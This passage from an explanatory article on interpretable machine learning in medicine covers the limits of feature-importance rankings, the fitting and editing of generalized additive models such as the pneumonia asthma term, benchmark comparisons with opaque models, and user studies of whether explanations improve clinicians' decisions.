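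The usual remedy is to repeat the training and report a range of ranks. *RoSHAP* (2026) treats each predictor's SHAP value as a distribution. A table might then show that urea, third in the published model, ranked between second and ninth in 95% of bootstrap samples, and most readers would then put little weight on its third place. Caraker and colleagues average SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and report a tie when they can't tell two predictors apart. But if the models differ only in their random starts, the results don't reflect the variation from drawing different patients, which was the larger source of variation in Miller and Blume's simulations.

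An average over 25 models also doesn't describe any of them exactly, so a hospital checking its installed model needs that model's own ranking. A researcher making a claim about stroke or kidney disease needs the average and an interval around it.

### Rare predictors sink

A mean absolute SHAP value averages over all patients, including those to whom a predictor hardly applies. Suppose 1% of patients have a condition that lowers the log-odds of death by 1 in the model. The SHAP value is −0.99 for patients with the condition and +0.01 for everyone else, so the mean absolute value is 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.02. A normally distributed laboratory measurement that raises the log-odds by only 0.1 per standard deviation has a mean absolute value of 0.08, so it ranks above the condition, with four times the importance.

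For an individual patient, the condition matters far more. It would lower a 20% risk of death to about 8%, while one standard deviation of the measurement would raise it to about 22%. If the condition resembled asthma in the pneumonia project, the model would seriously underestimate the risk of one patient in a hundred. The predictor responsible could still rank near the bottom, so authors who print only the top ten or twenty predictors would leave it out.

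Permutation importance has a similar bias. In Hooker and Mentch's formula, it depends on the squared weight times the predictor's variance, and a condition found in 1% of patients has a variance of only about 0.01. Shuffling either the condition or the measurement would therefore add about 0.02 to the error, so the two would look equally important.

A better table would give each condition's effect among the patients who have it. The condition would then score 0.99, well above the measurement's score. The table would also need confidence intervals, because small groups give noisy estimates. In a dataset the size of the pneumonia records, 1% is 142 patients, of whom about 15 would die at the average rate and about six if the condition lowered the log-odds by 1. The 95% interval for the effect would be roughly −1.8 to −0.2. With hundreds of rare conditions, some would rank near the top by chance,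 so the table is best used as a list of effects for doctors to examine.

### Direction and shape

The asthma-like condition would have the same mean absolute SHAP value if it raised the log-odds by 1 instead of lowering them by 1. Reversing the sign of the asthma weight in the 1990s logistic regression could likewise leave a ranking unchanged, so a ranking can't show whether a model has the sign wrong.

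Full effect plots show the predicted effect at every value of a predictor, which a single importance score cannot do. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, tested such plots on the pneumonia data. They trained a network on records in which blood oxygen and breathing rate had been reduced to a few bands, such as normal and high. They then fitted an additive model, with one curve per predictor, to predict the network's output from the original measurements. The curves had steps at the band boundaries, so they recovered a feature of the network that an importance score would have missed.

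Some types of plot also reproduce a model more accurately than others. For an ordinary network trained on the pneumonia data, Tan and colleagues' curves reproduced the network's log-odds with a typical error of 0.35, compared with 0.46 for curves built from SHAP values and 0.47 for partial dependence plots.

All these plots can hide interactions. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) illustrates this with bicycle hire, which peaks at commuting times on working days and around midday on days off. A single curve for the time of day averages the two patterns and describes neither. Similarly, if a drug raised risk in patients with kidney disease and lowered it by the same amount in an equal number of other patients, its curve would be flat. Separate curves for the two groups would reveal the difference, but a person or program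 would first have to identify kidney disease as the variable to split on.

Plots also take longer to read than a ranking, but a doctor could look through 46 of them in an afternoon. The plot for a yes-or-no finding such as asthma has only two points. That is a reasonable amount of work for a model that will affect thousands of admissions.

### Importance is not a causal effect

Shuffling a predictor changes the numbers a model receives but nothing about the patients. If creatinine ranks high, entering a lower value will usually change the predicted risk substantially. But a treatment that removed creatinine from the blood without helping the kidneys would probably not save anyone.

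Conditional importance can help with this but doesn't solve it. Strobl and colleagues describe a study of surgery in which hospitals with more complications also had more deaths. The correlation disappeared once the researchers accounted for how ill the patients were, because hospitals with many serious cases had more of both. A model without a measure of severity could therefore rely heavily on complications, but if severity were included, the conditional importance of complications would be close to zero. However, the method can adjust only for what the hospital has recorded, and the pneumonia data did not include the faster and more intensive care that asthmatics received.

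Fisher and colleagues give three conditions under which a model's reliance on a treatment reflects the treatment's causal effect. The model must give the true average outcome for every kind of patient. Among patients with the same recorded characteristics, whether a patient was treated must be unrelated to how that patient would have fared with or without treatment. Every kind of patient must also have had some chance of being treated and some chance of going untreated. A randomized trial can guarantee the last two conditions, but ordinary hospital records rarely meet them.

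Even then, the score depends on both the size of the treatment's effect and how common the treatment is. If everyone receives a life-saving drug, shuffling the treatment column changes nothing, so the drug scores as unimportant. For a drug with the same effect on everybody, the amount by which reliance exceeds 1 is about 25 times as large when half the patients receive it as when 1% do. A treatment that helps some patients and harms others can also score highly even if its average effect is zero. A doctor who wants to know what a treatment does should therefore estimate its effect directly, preferably from a trial.

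### Whether agreement with medical knowledge validates a model

Zihni and colleagues point out that rankings have no gold standard, so researchers can judge them only against medical knowledge and by repeating the study. They considered the boosted model's ranking the most reliable of the five because it placed age and severity clearly first and gave clot-dissolving treatment slightly more importance than the remaining variables. They also found the agreement between models encouraging but asked for further validation.

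Agreement about the top predictors is weak evidence that a model is sound. Age and severity predict the outcome of a stroke so strongly that almost any model with an AUC above 0.8 will rely on them, whatever else it has learned. A pneumonia model that wrongly treats asthma as lowering the risk of death could also have a sensible list of top ten predictors. The faults that doctors most need to find often involve rare conditions, effects in the wrong direction, or interactions, all of which a ranking hides.

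A ranking that conflicts with medical knowledge is more informative than one that agrees with it. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in five has a serious fault, and that the top predictors look sensible in 90% of the faulty models and 98% of the sound ones. A sensible ranking should then lower a doctor's estimate of the chance of a fault only from 20% to 19%, while a strange one should raise it to 56%. The blood-pressure drugs near the top of the hypertension model's ranking were this kind of warning.

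A strange ranking doesn't prove that a model is wrong. Diabetes is known to worsen stroke outcomes, so the network that rated it as highly as age may have exaggerated a real effect or reflected something particular to these patients. Doctors' expectations can also be wrong, as they were about radical mastectomy. If a team drops every model that surprises them, the remaining models will agree with medical opinion partly because the team chose them for that agreement.

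Researchers can make the check more demanding by asking doctors, before anyone sees the results, to write down the direction and rough size of the effect they expect for each predictor, including the rare ones. They can then compare these expectations with the full effect plots. If doctors expected an effect of +0.5 for asthma and the model fitted −1, the difference would stand out even if asthma ranked 40th of 46.

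## When a generalized additive model is enough

A generalized additive model (GAM) adds up one curve per predictor:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_m(x_m)$$

Here *p* is the patient's risk, $\beta_0$ is a constant, and each *f* is a shape function, the curve that shows how one predictor raises or lowers risk. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Because a GAM can also fit nonlinear curves, it may capture much of the gain that studies attribute to machine learning, and people can still inspect every curve.

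Software usually shifts each curve so that its average over the training patients is zero. The constant then represents the average risk, and a patient's value adds to that risk where the curve is above zero. Caruana and colleagues fitted such a model to the pneumonia records, with some two-predictor terms added. The table shows an example for a patient aged 86 with a temperature above 41.5 °C, whose other terms add up to zero.

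| Step | Added | Total log-odds | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | −2.197 | 10% |
| Age 86 | +0.35 | −1.847 | 14% |
| Very high fever | +1.0 | −0.847 | 30% |

The terms add up on the log-odds scale, so the same fever changes the percentage risk by different amounts in different patients. It raises this patient's risk from 14% to 30%, but would raise the risk of someone at the baseline from 10% to 23%.

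A doctor can also check a curve without considering a particular patient. In this model, the age curve is flat at −0.27 until about 50, crosses zero at about 70, reaches +0.20 at 82 and +0.35 at 86, and then roughly levels off. CURB65 accounts for age only by adding one point for patients aged 65 or over.

### How software fits the curves

The older method uses splines. The software looks for curves that fit the outcomes without bending too much, by minimizing

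$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda\sum_k(\theta_{k+2} - 2\theta_{k+1} + \theta_k)^2$$

where $\theta_k$ is the height of a curve at the *k*-th of a series of evenly spaced points. The bracket is zero whenever three neighbouring heights lie on a straight line, so the penalty applies only to bends. If λ is very large, every curve becomes straight and the model turns into logistic regression. If λ is close to zero, the curves follow chance outcomes in the training data. This penalty comes from P-splines, a popular method that Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) extend in *Rethinking GA2Ms*.

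Traditional software fits the curves one at a time, a procedure called backfitting. It fits the age curve, then fits the urea curve to the variation that age doesn't explain, and cycles through the predictors until the curves stop changing.

The newer method uses gradient boosting but lets each small tree split on only one predictor. The software cycles through the predictors many times, adding a small correction to one predictor's curve at each step. The finished model may contain thousands of trees, but all the trees that split on age add up to a single age curve, so nobody needs to read the trees. An ordinary boosted model mixes several predictors in each tree, so its trees don't add up to one curve per predictor. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a widely used version of the newer method that can also include terms for pairs of predictors.

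Boosted curves have steps, and it can be hard to tell which steps are real. The age curve for pneumonia jumps at 67 and again at 86, and falls after 100. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump may reflect retirement, which could change people's activity and health insurance. They find the second harder to explain, and they think the fall is probably an error, since very few patients were that old. To help judge the steps, they fitted the model to 100 resamples of the patients, averaged the results, and used the spread among the 100 curves as rough error bars.

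Their spline version missed such details, and its accuracy was closer to that of logistic regression. They concluded that splines tend to smooth too much. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, complains instead that EBM curves are often so irregular that nobody can check them against medical knowledge. Both complaints can be fair, because a step at 67 may improve the predictions slightly but distract a doctor who is looking for serious faults. A hospital can fit both versions and measure how much lower the AUC is with the smoother curves.

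A neural additive model replaces each curve with a small network that receives only one predictor, and trains all the networks together. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, describe many variants, including one that needs fewer parameters because the predictors share a set of building blocks. The reader still sees one plotted curve per predictor, as in any other GAM.

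### Adding pairs of predictors

A plain GAM can't represent an interaction, because each predictor's curve is the same for every patient. A GA2M adds terms for selected pairs:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(j,k)} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

The software first fits the best GAM it can, with one curve for each predictor. It then calculates the residuals, the differences between the outcomes and the GAM's predictions, and ranks every pair of predictors by how much of this remaining error the pair could explain. It adds the highest-ranked pairs to the model and uses cross-validation to choose how many. The 46 pneumonia findings form 1,035 pairs, of which the software kept ten, so the final model had 56 terms.

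A reader can view each pair of variables as a heat map. In the map for age and cancer, risk is highest for the youngest patients with cancer, while among patients without cancer it rises with age. Caruana and colleagues attribute this pattern to the difference between childhood and adult cancers.

Adding pairs makes a model harder to read, because the effect of age is then spread over the age curve and every heat map that includes age. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* measures this in a GA2M of bicycle hire, where the hour of the day had one curve and seven heat maps. Changing the hour from 8 am to 10 am on a working day lowered predicted hires by 257 to 430 for most rows, depending on the other predictors. In a plain GAM, that change would always have the same effect.

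### The first clinical results

Caruana and colleagues compared five kinds of model on two tasks. For pneumonia, they used the same training and test patients as the 1990s study. For readmission within 30 days, they trained on 195,901 patients from 2011 and 2012 and tested on 100,823 from 2013. The table gives the AUCs.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
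| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |

The GA2M had the highest AUC for pneumonia and about the same AUC as boosting for readmission. The pneumonia test group included only about 470 deaths, so each AUC has a standard error of about 0.01. The standard error is smaller for differences between models tested on the same patients, but the GA2M's lead of 0.008 over boosting could still be partly due to chance. The readmission AUCs are much more precise, with a standard error of about 0.003.

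In both tasks the curves contributed much more than the pairs. They accounted for 0.011 of the GA2M's 0.014 gain in AUC over logistic regression for pneumonia, and 0.027 of its 0.031 gain for readmission. The pneumonia regression was also a stronger baseline than most. Medical experts had divided each measurement into ranges, including ten age bands, so the predicted risk could rise and fall. When the team gave the GA2M the same ranges, its AUC dropped by about 0.01, so most of its advantage came from using exact measurements.

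The GA2M also recovered most of the gain of about 0.02 that the 1990s project had given up when it rejected neural networks.

### Repairing the asthma term

Asthma has its own graph in the pneumonia model, with one value for patients who have it and another for those who don't. The graph shows lower risk for asthmatics, the pattern that had worried the 1990s team. An analyst can delete the term or redraw it so that asthma raises risk. Deleting it doesn't change the other graphs, and since every term averages zero, the average log-odds also stays the same. Caruana and colleagues would also edit or remove the similar terms for chronic lung disease and chest pain if further investigation found the same cause.

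Other graphs exposed problems in the records. The hospitals had coded heart rate as zero for 91% of patients, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, so no data supported the curve in the normal range. Zero also meant "not measured" for urea, and patients without a measurement had lower risk, presumably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy. If a hospital started testing everybody, healthy patients would lose this reduction in predicted risk even though their health had not changed.

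Editing a model usually makes it look worse on test data. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have asthma and five of them die, compared with 105 of the other 900. A model that used only asthma and gave asthmatics the lower risk would have an AUC of 0.53. Deleting the asthma term would reduce this to 0.50, and reversing it would reduce it to 0.47. In a model with many other predictors, the AUC would fall less, but it would still fall because the test records contain the same asthma pattern, even though the edit makes the model safer. Caruana and colleagues do not report an AUC for an edited model.

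Part of the edit can still be tested. If no pairwise term includes asthma, the edit changes the log-odds of all asthmatics by the same amount, so it can't change how patients rank within that group or among the other patients. The AUC within each group should stay exactly the same, and any change would mean there was a mistake.

The new value for asthma is harder to justify. The records don't include asthmatics who went without the special care, so someone must choose the value from other studies or from medical judgement. It is better to edit only the asthma term in the finished model than to delete the asthma column and retrain, because in retraining, related terms such as wheezing and chronic lung disease could absorb part of the pattern.

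In a later project, doctors inspected every part of an EBM that predicted readmission to intensive care within three days, and removed those they considered problematic. The resulting model used 67 predictors and had an AUC of 0.680, about the same as gradient boosting. This suggests that a model can be edited this way without losing much accuracy, although both models ranked patients rather poorly.

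### What larger comparisons found

Researchers have since compared GAMs with opaque models on many datasets, because two good results don't establish a rule. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) tested seven kinds of GAM against seven other methods on 20 tabular datasets. The other methods were linear or logistic regression, decision trees, random forests, two boosting programs and two kinds of neural network. The researchers tuned every method extensively, in a total of 68,500 model runs. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data.

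That conclusion means only that a readable model can match the opaque ones on some datasets. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) reports that EBMs and a neural GAM called IGANN best combined accuracy and readability in Kruschel and colleagues' results. The paper also compares 16 readable methods on 216 other datasets. EBMs were among the clear leaders at predicting quantities, but for yes-or-no outcomes the best method varied from dataset to dataset, with no stable ranking. A hospital should therefore try several readable models before it decides that none is accurate enough.

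How well a GAM compares with boosting also depends on the kind of outcome. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* found that XGBoost beat a plain GAM on 12 of 14 datasets where the outcome was a quantity, such as the number of bicycles hired, but on only 5 of 10 where it was a category. A yes-or-no outcome contains less information than a measured quantity, so complicated patterns are probably harder to learn from it. Most clinical risk models predict yes-or-no outcomes, the kind for which GAMs compare more favourably.

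The gap between a GAM and more flexible models differed widely between two datasets that Koike used. For bicycle hire, the typical error was 142 with linear regression, 100 with a GAM, 49 with a GA2M and 41 with XGBoost, because the effect of the hour depends heavily on whether it is a working day. For diabetes in 70,692 people, the AUC was 0.825 with logistic regression, 0.829 with a GAM and 0.831 with a GA2M, while XGBoost and a deep network reached at most 0.824. XGBoost ran with its default settings, so careful tuning might have put it level or slightly ahead.

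#### Clinical comparisons

The gap between GAMs and opaque models is usually small in clinical data. In *Leveraging interpretable machine learning in intensive care*, Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2025) predicted death and length of stay from the public MIMIC records. Their GAMs had AUCs 0.002 to 0.009 below those of the best opaque models, even when they used just 2.2% of the available predictors. In the studies of adults in Ontario and of heart transplants, EBMs matched the best opaque model or came within 0.002 of it. The largest gap in the comparisons described so far is 0.017, in the reply to Rudin.

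In the earlier net-benefit example, a gain of about 0.025 in AUC was equivalent to roughly four more correctly treated patients per 1,000. If the benefit shrinks in proportion, a gap of 0.005 is equivalent to less than one such patient per 1,000. A national programme might still want that benefit, but many hospitals could reasonably give it up for a model that doctors can inspect and repair.

#### Performance on unfamiliar patients

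Opaque models may lose some of their advantage when new patients differ from the training patients. Dimitriadis and colleagues tested a spline GA2M on 300 datasets, where it ranked 7th of 32 methods at predicting yes-or-no outcomes and 11th of 29 at predicting quantities. They then removed whole regions from the training data of some datasets, so the models had to predict cases unlike any they had seen. The GA2M's performance fell less than that of the boosting program LightGBM in 18 of the 22 datasets they compared.

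Splines probably had the advantage because they continue smoothly across a gap in the data, whereas trees can only reuse the predictions from its edges. But the median advantage was only about half the average, which was raised by a few extreme datasets. All 22 datasets also involved predicting quantities, such as house prices. The relationship between predictors and outcome stayed the same in these tests, whereas a new hospital may treat or record patients differently. A GAM that had learned the asthma pattern would still apply it at the new hospital, as would a boosted model.

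### Newer readable models

Several methods from 2026 are designed to improve on the standard GA2M. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) fit an opaque model, TabPFN, to choose the interactions. A second program identifies which groups of predictors TabPFN uses together for each case, and the groups that appear most often become terms in an EBM. As with the falls model in Scotland, the opaque model is used in designing the readable one but makes none of its predictions.

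They tested this on 79 small datasets, each with ten predictors and fewer than 2,000 cases. They ranked nine ways of choosing interactions by how well the resulting model predicted yes-or-no outcomes. Their method had an average rank of 3.05, compared with 3.81 for the standard method, which ranks interactions on residuals. An average rank doesn't show how large the improvement was. The method is also least necessary with so few predictors, because ten predictors form only 45 pairs.

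Koike's bivariate additive model makes each term simpler. Every term is a single smooth hill or valley in a plot of two predictors, so a reader needs to note only its location, width and height. With 15 such terms, the model had an AUC of 0.824 for diabetes, slightly below the GAM's 0.829. In the bicycle data its error was 66, much lower than the GAM's 100, because it could represent the interaction between hour and working day.

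#### Point scores as simple GAMs

A point score such as CURB65 is also a GAM, whose curves are step functions with few steps. Georgantas and Richiardi (2026), in *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores*, use this fact to build scores directly. Their program adds many trees with a single split each, then merges those that split at the same value. One such score, based on people in the UK Biobank study, predicts future hospital admission with heart failure. It gives 0.9 points for an age between 60 and 70, 0.4 for being male and 1.1 for smoking. A 65-year-old man who smokes has 2.4 points from these three items, which corresponds to a rate of admission about 11 times that of a non-smoking woman under 50 who is otherwise the same.

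The table gives the AUCs for their four yes-or-no outcomes. AutoScore is an established program that builds point scores from regressions.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | AutoScore | Boosted score | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | 0.745 | 0.720 | 0.743 | 0.756 |
| Heart disease | 0.782 | 0.784 | 0.786 | 0.801 |
| Diabetes | 0.825 | 0.801 | 0.817 | 0.820 |
| Credit | 0.789 | 0.764 | 0.776 | 0.801 |

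The boosted scores beat AutoScore on all four datasets and needed only 17 rules on average, compared with 41 for AutoScore. But they did worse than ordinary logistic regression on three of the four, so rounding measurements into a few ranges often hurt performance more than the curves helped. That loss may be acceptable if a doctor has to add up the risk by hand, but a GAM with full curves is a better choice if a computer calculates it.

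### What an additive model leaves out

The conditions under which a GA2M is enough follow from what its equation omits. A patient's true log-odds are the sum of four parts:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k) + r(x)$$

The last part, *r*, contains whatever depends on three or more predictors together, and a GA2M leaves it out. The model can match an opaque one only if *r* is small and the hospital has enough patients to estimate the other parts. It is useful as a readable model only if it also has few enough terms for people to inspect and the data show which predictor accounts for an effect.

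In images and raw signals, *r* is nearly everything. A GAM of an X-ray would have one curve for each pixel's brightness. But a shadow from pneumonia can appear in many places, and the same brightness can come from a rib or an infection, depending on the surrounding pixels. No sum of functions of one or two pixels can represent this well. A GAM can still use findings that a radiologist or a network has extracted from the image.

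#### Three-way interactions

Tabular data can contain such patterns too. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* includes a simulation in which the effect of one predictor depended on the signs of two others. A plain GAM explained 48% of the variation in the outcome, a GA2M explained 71%, and a model with a separate curve for each combination of signs explained 99%. A medical example would be a drug that is dangerous only for patients who have kidney disease and also take a second drug.

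Strong patterns of this kind seem uncommon in ordinary tabular data. Dimitriadis and colleagues found no significant improvement from three-way terms in their first trials, and the small gaps in the clinical studies suggest the same. A rare combination could still matter greatly to the few patients who have it while having little effect on the AUC. If doctors already know about it, an analyst can add it to the GAM as a single yes-or-no predictor.

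#### Too few patients

Fitting a curve takes more data than fitting a straight line. Of the 46 pneumonia findings, 18 are measurements or counts that need a curve and 28 are yes-or-no items. If each curve takes about four parameters, a GAM has 100 parameters and a straight-line regression has 46. By the rough rule of ten events per parameter, the GAM needs 1,000 deaths and the regression needs 460. The training records contained about 1,070 deaths, just enough for the GAM. A hospital with 200 patients would have about 22 deaths. In Ebrahim's simulations, the GAM was the worst-calibrated of the main models at that sample size. With so few patients, a penalized regression on a few predictors is safer.

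#### Thousands of terms

The readmission model had 4,456 terms, one for each of 3,956 predictors and 500 for pairs of predictors. A doctor who spent 30 seconds on each term would need 37 hours to read them all. Caruana and colleagues point out that usually fewer than 100 terms matter for any one patient, and the software can sort these by how much they raise or lower that patient's risk. Sorting helps explain a single prediction, but it doesn't help someone look for a fault like the asthma pattern, which could be in any of the terms.

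Such a model is readable in principle but about as hard to audit as a black box. The best remedy is to use fewer predictors, and the intensive-care results with 2.2% of predictors suggest that this can reduce performance very little. However, *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) found that on datasets with very many predictors, neural GAMs restricted to 500 predictors performed well, while those restricted to 50 did worse than other GAMs.

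### Concurvity

Correlated predictors cause a problem that is easy to miss, because it affects the curves without affecting the predictions. Concurvity means that some curve of one predictor nearly equals a sum of curves of the others. In the simplest case, with two predictors and $h_1(x_1) \approx h_2(x_2)$, the software can add any multiple Δ of the first to one curve and subtract the same multiple of the second from the other:

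$$f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) \approx \bigl[f_1(x_1) + \Delta h_1(x_1)\bigr] + \bigl[f_2(x_2) - \Delta h_2(x_2)\bigr]$$

When two variables are nearly identical, moving part of the effect from one to the other changes both curves but hardly changes the predictions. In the earlier example, creatinine and urea were nearly identical, and each raised the log-odds by 0.6 per standard deviation. A model with slopes of 3.0 for creatinine and −1.8 for urea would predict almost the same risks, but its urea curve would slope downwards, wrongly suggesting that kidney failure protects patients.

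This makes editing dangerous, because a doctor might mistake the downward urea curve for another asthma pattern and delete it. For a patient with a baseline risk of 10% and both markers one standard deviation above average, the original model correctly predicts a risk of 27%. The edited model predicts 69%, because the urea curve no longer offsets the creatinine curve. Before editing a term, an analyst should therefore check which other predictors are correlated with it.

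Zhang and colleagues demonstrate the problem with simulated data. The outcome depended directly on three predictors, but a fourth was closely related to one of them. A neural additive model with the three correct predictors had a typical error of 0.528, and replacing the related predictor with the fourth raised the error to 0.539. An analyst who saw only these results could easily choose the wrong set. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) compares GAM algorithms on ten real datasets, including the pneumonia records, and reports that different algorithms led to different insights.

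Some programs penalize curves that are correlated with each other. If two predictors are identical, such a program arbitrarily keeps one and drops the other. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the penalty removed the linear correlation between two curves but left a nonlinear dependence. They recommend giving experts several equally good models instead of one. They consider a single stable model sufficient when the aim is predictable automated decisions, but not when people want to learn about the disease.

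Concurvity weakens the case for GAMs, but they still differ from black boxes because their curves show exactly how the model calculates each risk. The curves don't show whether creatinine or urea is what matters in patients, and a variable-importance ranking can't show that either.

### A test on the hospital's own data

An analyst can find out whether a hospital's data meet these conditions by fitting both kinds of model, since there is no general rule for deciding this. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) calls it a common mistake to use an opaque model where a readable one would have been enough, and recommends starting with simple models and moving to GAMs before trying anything more complex. For a fair comparison, the analyst should train the GA2M and the boosted model on the same patients with the same predictors, tune both,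 and recalibrate them if necessary.

The analyst then looks at the test patients whom the models place on opposite sides of the treatment threshold. Suppose the threshold is a 10% risk of death and there are 10,000 test patients. The boosted model alone puts 300 of them above the threshold, and the GA2M alone puts another 280 above it. If about 10% of each group die, neither model is better at identifying who needs treatment, and the hospital can use the GA2M. If 45 of the 300 die (15%) but only 17 of the 280 (6%), the boosted model detects real differences in risk that the GA2M misses. Using it would flag 28 more of the patients who die and raise eight fewer false alarms, a gain in net benefit of about 0.003.

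In that case, the analyst can fit a small decision tree to the difference between the two predictions to see which patients they differ on. If the tree identifies a recognizable group, such as patients with kidney disease who take two particular drugs, the analyst can add that combination to the GA2M and repeat the comparison. The analyst should also retrain the boosted model on resampled patients, because a group that changes from one resample to the next is probably noise.

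Doctors should examine the group before anyone adds it, because the boosted model may match the recorded outcomes for the wrong reason. For example, if most of the 280 patients whom only the GA2M rated as high-risk had asthma, the boosted model's advantage would come from the asthma pattern.

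## Whether clinicians decide better with a model they can read

A readable model could help developers find faults before a hospital uses it, help clinicians make better decisions at the bedside, and help patients understand or challenge those decisions. A model that helps one group may not help the others. A developer can spend weeks studying an age curve, while a doctor in an emergency department may have two minutes to look at a predicted risk.

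Most studies measure which models or explanations people prefer, or how much people trust them. These measures are weak evidence of benefit, because people can like and trust a model that makes their decisions worse. Experiments that measure the accuracy of decisions are more informative, and trials that measure patients' health are better still.

### Whether people use a readable model more wisely

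Hatherley and colleagues argued that a less accurate readable model could help patients more than a black box if doctors followed its advice more often. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people do follow readable models more. In four experiments with 3,800 members of the public, participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression. Some saw the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions. The model had either two predictors or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

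In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-predictor model were best at guessing its predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-predictor model as a black box. They would have done better to follow the model more closely, because it was more accurate than they were.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was much too high. People who could see this weight had a better chance of noticing the problem, but their estimates were closer to the inflated price than those of people who saw a black box. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 people and prices typical of the whole United States.

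The third experiment measured how far people moved towards the model's advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is a person's first estimate, $m$ is the model's prediction and $u_2$ is the person's final estimate. Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has given the prediction a weight of 0.5. The average weight was about the same for the readable two-predictor model and the opaque eight-predictor one.

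However, people who saw the weights corrected the model's mistakes better in this experiment than in the first two, possibly because they had estimated every price before seeing the model. In the fourth experiment, some people saw a message pointing out the unusual apartments, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues therefore suspect that people overlook unusual apartments because the weights overload them with information. A hospital could likewise ask doctors for their own estimate first and flag patients with unusual combinations of findings.

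Doctors know much more about pneumonia than most people know about New York apartments, so they may be better at spotting a bad prediction. But the little evidence from doctors doesn't suggest they follow readable models more. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) cites a study by Pálfi and colleagues in which charts of a regression's weights did not increase GPs' trust in an algorithm or their use of its advice. These results don't support the main assumption of Hatherley and colleagues' argument, though they don't refute the argument either.

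Researchers often rank algorithms from readable but weak to accurate but opaque without asking the algorithms' users. *Stop Ordering Machine Learning Algorithms by Their Explainability!* reports a user study of five common algorithms on four datasets. Users perceived a much less gradual trade-off between performance and explainability than the usual ranking implies, and the trade-off varied with the situation. The study measured perceptions, so it doesn't show which algorithm leads to better decisions. It does suggest that a hospital should show a model to its own doctors before assuming they will find it clear.

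### Whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model

If explanations work as a safeguard, clinicians should rely on a model less when its explanation shows that something is wrong. Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and colleagues tested this in a 2023 trial with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to Physician's Weekly, each participant saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. The Hospitalist reports that 226 participants also saw explanations and 231 did not.

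The explanations marked the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had used. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how, for the biased models, they marked irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who understood the marks had good reason to ignore the prediction.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) reports two more experiments. In one, 623 members of the public looked at photographs of skin and decided whether each showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. In the other, 153 primary care doctors had to name the disease. Everyone saw an AI prediction, either alone or with a heat map, similar images or a written explanation from a language model. The AI was right in 10 of the 12 cases shown to each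 member of the public and in about 79% of the doctors' cases.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a May 2026 review, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with a prediction, then with both the prediction and a heat map. The table shows the change in accuracy from reading without AI, in percentage points. For the two skin experiments, the explanation is the one written by the language model.

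| Participants and task | Prediction alone | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital clinicians, standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Hospital clinicians, biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |
| Neurosurgeons, brain scans | +5.2 | +6.0 |
| Primary care doctors, skin disease | +25.8 | +17.7 |
| Public, melanoma or mole | +4.8 | +7.7 |

The predictions affected clinicians' accuracy much more than the explanations did. Clinicians lost 11 points with the biased model, and the explanations recovered only about two of them. The 95% interval for this improvement, −2.7 to 7.2, includes a moderate benefit, but even the top of that range would not undo the harm. pslhub's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) also summarizes the trial as showing that explanations did not mitigate the effect of biased predictions. The neurosurgeons' extra gain of 0.8 points was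 not statistically significant. The primary care doctors' deficit of 8.1 points with written explanations was not significant either, so it does not establish that explanations made them worse.

Among the public, written explanations mainly made people follow the AI more. When the AI was right, their accuracy rose by 13.4 points with a written explanation and 8.6 without one. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1 points with an explanation and 14.6 without. If those effects held for other models, adding a written explanation to the prediction would raise average accuracy for any model that was right more than about 58% of the time. People would gain by deferring more to a mostly accurate system, even though the explanations did not help them recognize its mistakes.

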